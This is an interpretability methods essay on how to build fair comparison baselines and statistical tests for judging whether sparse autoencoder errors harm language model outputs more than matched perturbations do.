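The easiest claim to establish is that the error does more harm than arbitrary noise. The null distribution consists of isotropic perturbations with the same norm as the error, and Gurnee rejected it experimentally for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. This is a weak test, since mixtures also do more harm than such noise.

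A stronger claim is that the error does more harm than ordinary variation between activations. The null distribution for this claim consists of perturbations as long as the error, either along mixture directions or along a single real activation minus the mean. Lee and Heimersheim tested the claim with mixtures, and the result depended on the layer.

Finally, the error could do more harm at its own token than it would at a different one. An experimenter could test this by taking the SAE's errors from other tokens, scaling them to the length of this token's error, and adding them to this token's activation. If the token's own error still had the larger effect, it would have to lie along directions that matter for this token in particular.

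One of these claims can be true while another is false. If an SAE's errors always ran along one very sensitive direction, they would do more harm than mixtures, but no more than errors taken from other tokens, which would run along the same direction. An SAE's errors could also lie mostly in directions that usually have little effect on the model's output, and still do unusual harm at the tokens where they occur.

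### Equal length, unequal effect

All these nulls match the error's length, but perturbations of equal length can have very different effects. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, moved activations by the same distance δ either by rotating the activation x without changing its length or by rescaling it without changing its direction. For an activation of length 20 and δ = 1, that means a rotation of about 3° or a 5% change in length.

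In Pythia-410M, whose activations had lengths of about 15 to 25 at the chosen layers, rotation by δ = 1 raised the loss by 0.368 and rescaling raised it by 0.009, a reported ratio of 42.9. The ratio fell to 5.4 at δ = 5 and to 1.4 at δ = 20, where both perturbations had damaged the predictions so badly that they could hardly get worse.

Vardhan and Teja got these figures by perturbing every token position at each of eight consecutive layers, so the ratio for a single perturbation at one layer could be quite different. But the result agrees with Gurnee's finding that rescaling an activation had almost no effect on GPT-2 small.

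The ratio also depends on the model and the measure. In TinyLlama, rescaling did about five times as much damage to the loss as rotation when δ was small. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses a different method to normalise activations before each layer. But both methods cancel a uniform rescaling of their input, so the difference between them doesn't obviously explain the result. If TinyLlama's activations are much shorter than Pythia's, the same δ might shrink them almost to nothing, a far more drastic change.

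Rescaling was again more harmful than rotation on a test of subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M. At δ = 5, rescaling cut accuracy by 20.4 percentage points and rotation cut it by 1.6. It is strange that rotation left agreement almost intact while raising the loss from 4.1 to 7.9, so this part of the result needs replication.

SAE errors change both the length and the direction of an activation, and how far the activation turns depends partly on whether it gets longer or shorter. For example, a perturbation of length 20 at right angles to an activation of length 56 turns it by about 20°. If half of the perturbation's squared length instead goes into lengthening the activation, the turn is only 11°. If that half goes into shortening it, the turn is 19°, because the perpendicular component is added to a shorter vector.

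### What to match, and how

Each property in the table could explain an error's large effect even if the error is not pathological. Using a baseline that shares the property with the error rules out that explanation.

| Property | Rival explanation | Baseline that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer pushes do more harm | Any direction, scaled to the error's length at each token |
| Change of norm and angle | The error turns the activation further than another push of the same length | A push with the same component along x and a random remainder |
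| Covariance | The error lies where activations vary most, and the model is sensitive there | A mixture direction or covariance-matched noise |
| Overlap with the base activation | Removing existing content does extra harm | A push with the same components along x and along the mean activation |
| Correlation across positions | Similar errors at neighbouring tokens add up | Perturbing one position only, or taking the pushes for all positions from one other text |
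| Sparsity in latents | A push on a few features crosses thresholds that a diffuse push doesn't | A real activation minus the mean, or a sum of a few decoder directions |
| Closeness to real activations | The reconstruction is unlike anything the model normally processes | Pushes that end about as close to real activations as the reconstruction does |

A baseline must match the error's length at every token, because harm grows faster than length. Suppose that two equally sensitive tokens have errors of length 10 and 30, and that KL divergence grows with the square of the length. Two random perturbations of the average length, 20, would then cause 20% less total KL divergence than two of length 10 and 30. The SAE's errors would look worse than the baseline even if their directions were ordinary.

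Results from other kinds of approximation can also mislead without a length control. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) replaced activations with simpler approximations and measured the KL divergence at the output. Tokens with larger relative errors had larger KL divergences, with rank correlations often above 0.7 in larger models. The paper takes this as a sign that the approximation fails where it matters most for the model's function, but the correlation alone can't show this, because larger errors in almost any direction would increase the KL divergence.

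A single construction takes care of length, norm, angle and most of the overlap with the base. Split the error into a part along x and a part t at right angles to it:

e = −s·x + t

Then keep the first part and replace the second with a random vector of the same length:

e′ = −s·x + ‖t‖·u

where u is a unit vector at right angles to x, drawn from mixtures or any other chosen distribution. The vector x + e′ has the same distance from x, the same angle to it and the same length as the SAE's reconstruction. Gurnee's distance-matched and angle-matched vectors each fixed only one of the first two.

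The same method works for several nuisance directions at once. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by, for example, x, the mean activation and the largest principal component. The comparison perturbation is then

e′ = Pe + ‖e − Pe‖·u

with u now outside that space. Including the largest principal component matters because covariance-matched noise can consist of little else. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured its share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models and found between 70% and 99.9%, with 97% in GPT-2. Leaving out the first position of each text reduced the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7%, so that precaution isn't always enough.

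Sparsity is harder to match. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a shuffle that could help. It moves each active latent's value to another latent, using the same random reassignment for all inputs, so the number of active latents and their values stay the same. The shuffle made the SAE's reconstructions worse, which shows that the identities of the latents matter as well as their sparsity. For perturbations, one could decode the shuffled latents without the constant offset and scale the result to the error's length. Many different shuffles would be needed to estimate the spread. It would also be better to exchange values between latents that fire about equally often, as Giglemiani and colleagues did in their frequency-matched activations.

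An SAE's error is what remains after subtracting its best sparse sum of latents, so we have no general reason to expect the error to be sparse in the same latents. Matching sparsity makes most sense if we suspect that the SAE drops whole features.

### Matching too much

Matching everything in the table and then adding more can hide a pathological error, because e′ becomes more like e as the copied space in the formula above grows. If that space includes every direction, e′ is identical to e, and no error could look pathological.

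An error also stops looking pathological, and much sooner, if the baseline matches the error's share in the directions the model is sensitive to. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, is equally sensitive to 25 of them, and ignores the rest. Isotropic noise puts about 3.3% of its squared length in those 25 dimensions. If an SAE's error puts 12% there, it does about 3.7 times as much harm as noise of the same length. A baseline that also puts 12% there would do the same harm on average, so the error would look ordinary, because the baseline shares the property that makes the error harmful.

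Statisticians call this mistake controlling for a mediator. A trial of a drug that works by lowering blood pressure will show no benefit if it compares only patients whose blood pressure ended up the same. For SAE errors, the mediator is their concentration on sensitive directions. Matching that concentration makes sense in a later experiment, after the error has been shown to have a larger effect than a fair baseline, to test whether sensitivity accounts for the whole gap.

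Closeness to real activations carries the same risk. Finlayson and colleagues could easily tell real activations from Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance by how much the next layers lengthened them. Using this measure to select more realistic comparison vectors would make the selection depend on the later layers' responses, which the experiment is trying to compare. Distance to the nearest real activations is a safer criterion because it doesn't involve the later layers.

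Which properties of the error a baseline should match depends on the claim. Suppose an SAE drops common features, so that its errors lie mainly in directions where activations vary a lot. If the claim is that the error does more harm than ordinary variation, the baseline should have the covariance of activations, because the SAE's tendency to err in particular directions is part of what is being tested. That tendency is irrelevant if the claim concerns the link between an error and its own token, so the baseline should then control for it by having the covariance of the errors.

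### Attaching the error to the wrong input

The simplest way to get a baseline with the covariance of the errors is to use the errors themselves. For token i, choose a token j from another text and perturb the activation of token i by

δ = ‖eᵢ‖ · eⱼ / ‖eⱼ‖

Repeating this with many choices of j gives the null distribution for token i. The directions come from real SAE errors, so they keep any common offset, covariance and heavy tails in those errors' directions. But they lose their connection to the input, which *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found to be substantial.

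For small errors, the KL divergence caused by token i's own error eᵢ is about ½ eᵢᵀFᵢeᵢ, where Fᵢ is the model's sensitivity matrix at that token. Shuffling keeps each token's sensitivity matrix and error length but randomly reassigns the error directions among tokens. The average KL divergence can therefore differ between the original and shuffled errors only if error directions tend to agree, or disagree, with the sensitivities of their own tokens. Noise with a covariance pooled over all tokens can't isolate this effect, because its covariance also differs from that of the errors.

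This test is a proposal. Nobody appears to have published it for SAE errors, although researchers use similar swaps elsewhere. It is based on resample ablation, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines as replacing a component's value on one input with its value on another, independently drawn input.

The most closely related experiment may be one in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) on a model that matches images with text. The paper splits the model's representation of phrases such as "not a cat" into two parts and tests whether the residual part contains anything specific to the concept. Swapping the residuals between concepts 10,000 times lowered their average alignment from 0.65 to 0.51, so the residual is partly specific to its concept, but most of the alignment survived the swap. A comparison with random directions, whose alignment would average about zero, would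 not have shown how much alignment remains after a swap.

In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a similar swap removed nearly all accuracy on one task. The paper decodes likely tokens from a model's activations while the model processes meaningless filler, and a second model uses the decoded list to identify the hidden content. The second model's first guess was right 74.6% of the time with the correct list and 0.6% with a list from another example. SAE errors could fall anywhere between these two cases.

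One result suggests that SAE errors contain content specific to their inputs. The Alignment Forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports that removing error nodes from a circuit destroyed the model's performance, and that restoring a narrow group of SAE features in later layers repaired it completely. The later features evidently depended on something in the errors. Swapping errors between inputs would show whether those features need the error from the same input.

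The swap has to start from the original activation. If an experimenter instead keeps the SAE's reconstruction and replaces only the error node, the activation becomes x̂ᵢ − eⱼ, which differs from the original by eᵢ − eⱼ. For unrelated errors of equal length, this difference is 1.41 times as long as either error, so the swap would look too harmful.

Part of each error also points opposite to its own base activation. In a borrowed error, that part points opposite to a different activation, so the token's own error could do more harm just because it removes existing content. The experimenter can rule this out with the earlier construction, which keeps the own error's component along xᵢ and borrows only the direction of the rest.

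Even then, a larger effect from the token's own error wouldn't necessarily come from a flaw specific to the SAE. Any method that approximates an activation with fewer numbers loses some of that activation's own content, and the model may be especially sensitive to this loss. It would therefore be useful to also compare the SAE's error with the error from a simpler compression method, scaled to the same length. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs with 64 active latents to reconstructions from 64 principal components, and finds that the SAEs have smaller errors. It doesn't compare how much errors of equal length from the two methods harm the model, which would show whether the content SAEs lose is unusually important.

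The other token should come from a different text, because tokens from the same passage share topics and features. In GPT-2, it should also have the same position, because activations encode position. Stricter versions could use other occurrences of the same word, or the same word in similar sentences. If the gap disappeared as soon as the words matched, the harm would depend more on the current word than on its context. Near-duplicates of the original text would be too strict, because their errors are almost the same.

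If an experiment replaces the activations at every position, all the borrowed errors should come from one other text, in their original order, to preserve the correlation between neighbouring tokens.

### Comparing effects token by token

Very different results can have the same average. Suppose an SAE's error produces a KL divergence of 0.05 at each of ninety tokens and 0.55 at each of another ten, for an average of 0.10. The table gives two invented sets of baseline results for the same hundred tokens.

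| Tokens | SAE error | Average of draws, case A | Average of draws, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety tokens | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ten tokens | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| All tokens | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose also that the draws at each token stay within 40% of their average. In case A, the error is milder than every draw at ninety tokens and worse than every draw at the other ten. In case B, the error is typical of the draws at every token, but ten tokens are more sensitive to perturbation. To distinguish these cases, we have to compare the error with several draws at each token. The averages and a histogram of the SAE's KL values aren't enough.

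With m draws at a token, count the number b whose effect is at least as large as the error's. The token's p-value is then

p = (1 + b) / (m + 1)

The 1 in each place counts the error itself, since under the null hypothesis it is one more draw. With 500 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002, which isn't small enough to single out individual tokens in a large sample. Testing 10,000 tokens at an overall level of 5% with a Bonferroni correction requires p-values below 0.000005, and so about 200,000 draws per token.

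Looking at all the p-values together is more practical. If the errors were ordinary, the error's effect would be among the 25 largest of the 501 effects at about 5% of tokens, and larger than every draw's effect at about 0.2%. In case A, it is larger than every draw's effect at 10% of tokens. For this purpose, twenty draws at each of many tokens are better than 500 draws at a few.

The p-value is the same whether an error is slightly worse than every draw or twenty times worse, so it helps to report the log of the ratio of the error's KL divergence to the median of the draws. Taking this ratio at each token also cancels differences in overall fragility. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim relied on a similar cancellation, because the size of the response varied greatly from prompt to prompt but in much the same way for all directions.

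Tokens from one text aren't independent, so the number of tokens exaggerates the amount of evidence. For sequences of n tokens whose log ratios have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall mean is

1 + (n − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent tokens. With 128 tokens per sequence and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 13.7. Two million tokens would then be worth about 150,000 independent ones. To get honest error bars, one can resample whole sequences with replacement, keep all the tokens in each chosen sequence, and recalculate the result a thousand times or more.

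The same applies to anything else the tokens or comparisons share. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used each contrastive direction in many pairs, so they resampled directions rather than pairs. In a replication with ten SAEs trained on GPT-2, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* resampled training runs and articles together. A claim about a type of SAE needs several training runs as well as many texts, since one SAE might be unusual.

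A comparison at a single length can also mislead, as the fall from 42.9 to 1.4 in Pythia shows. The experimenter should push along the error and each comparison direction at a series of lengths, using the same random directions throughout. Picking the length with the biggest gap afterwards would be unfair. To correct for this, the experimenter can score each curve, including the error's, by its most extreme rank at any length, then compare the error's score with those of the random curves. This comparison is fair because every curve has the same number of chances to look extreme.

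Testing several layers creates a similar problem. With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Tests at different layers of one model aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but a single unusual layer is still weak evidence. It's better to report a ratio and an interval for each layer, with p-values corrected for the number of layers, than to pool the layers. In a pooled result, harmful errors at some layers and mild ones at others could cancel.

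Intervals are also necessary for claiming that errors are *not* pathological, since a test with too little data can miss a difference. Suppose the experimenter decides beforehand that a ratio below 1.25 is too small to matter. An interval from 0.9 to 1.1 would then support the claim that there is no meaningful difference, but one from 0.6 to 2.5 would be inconclusive.
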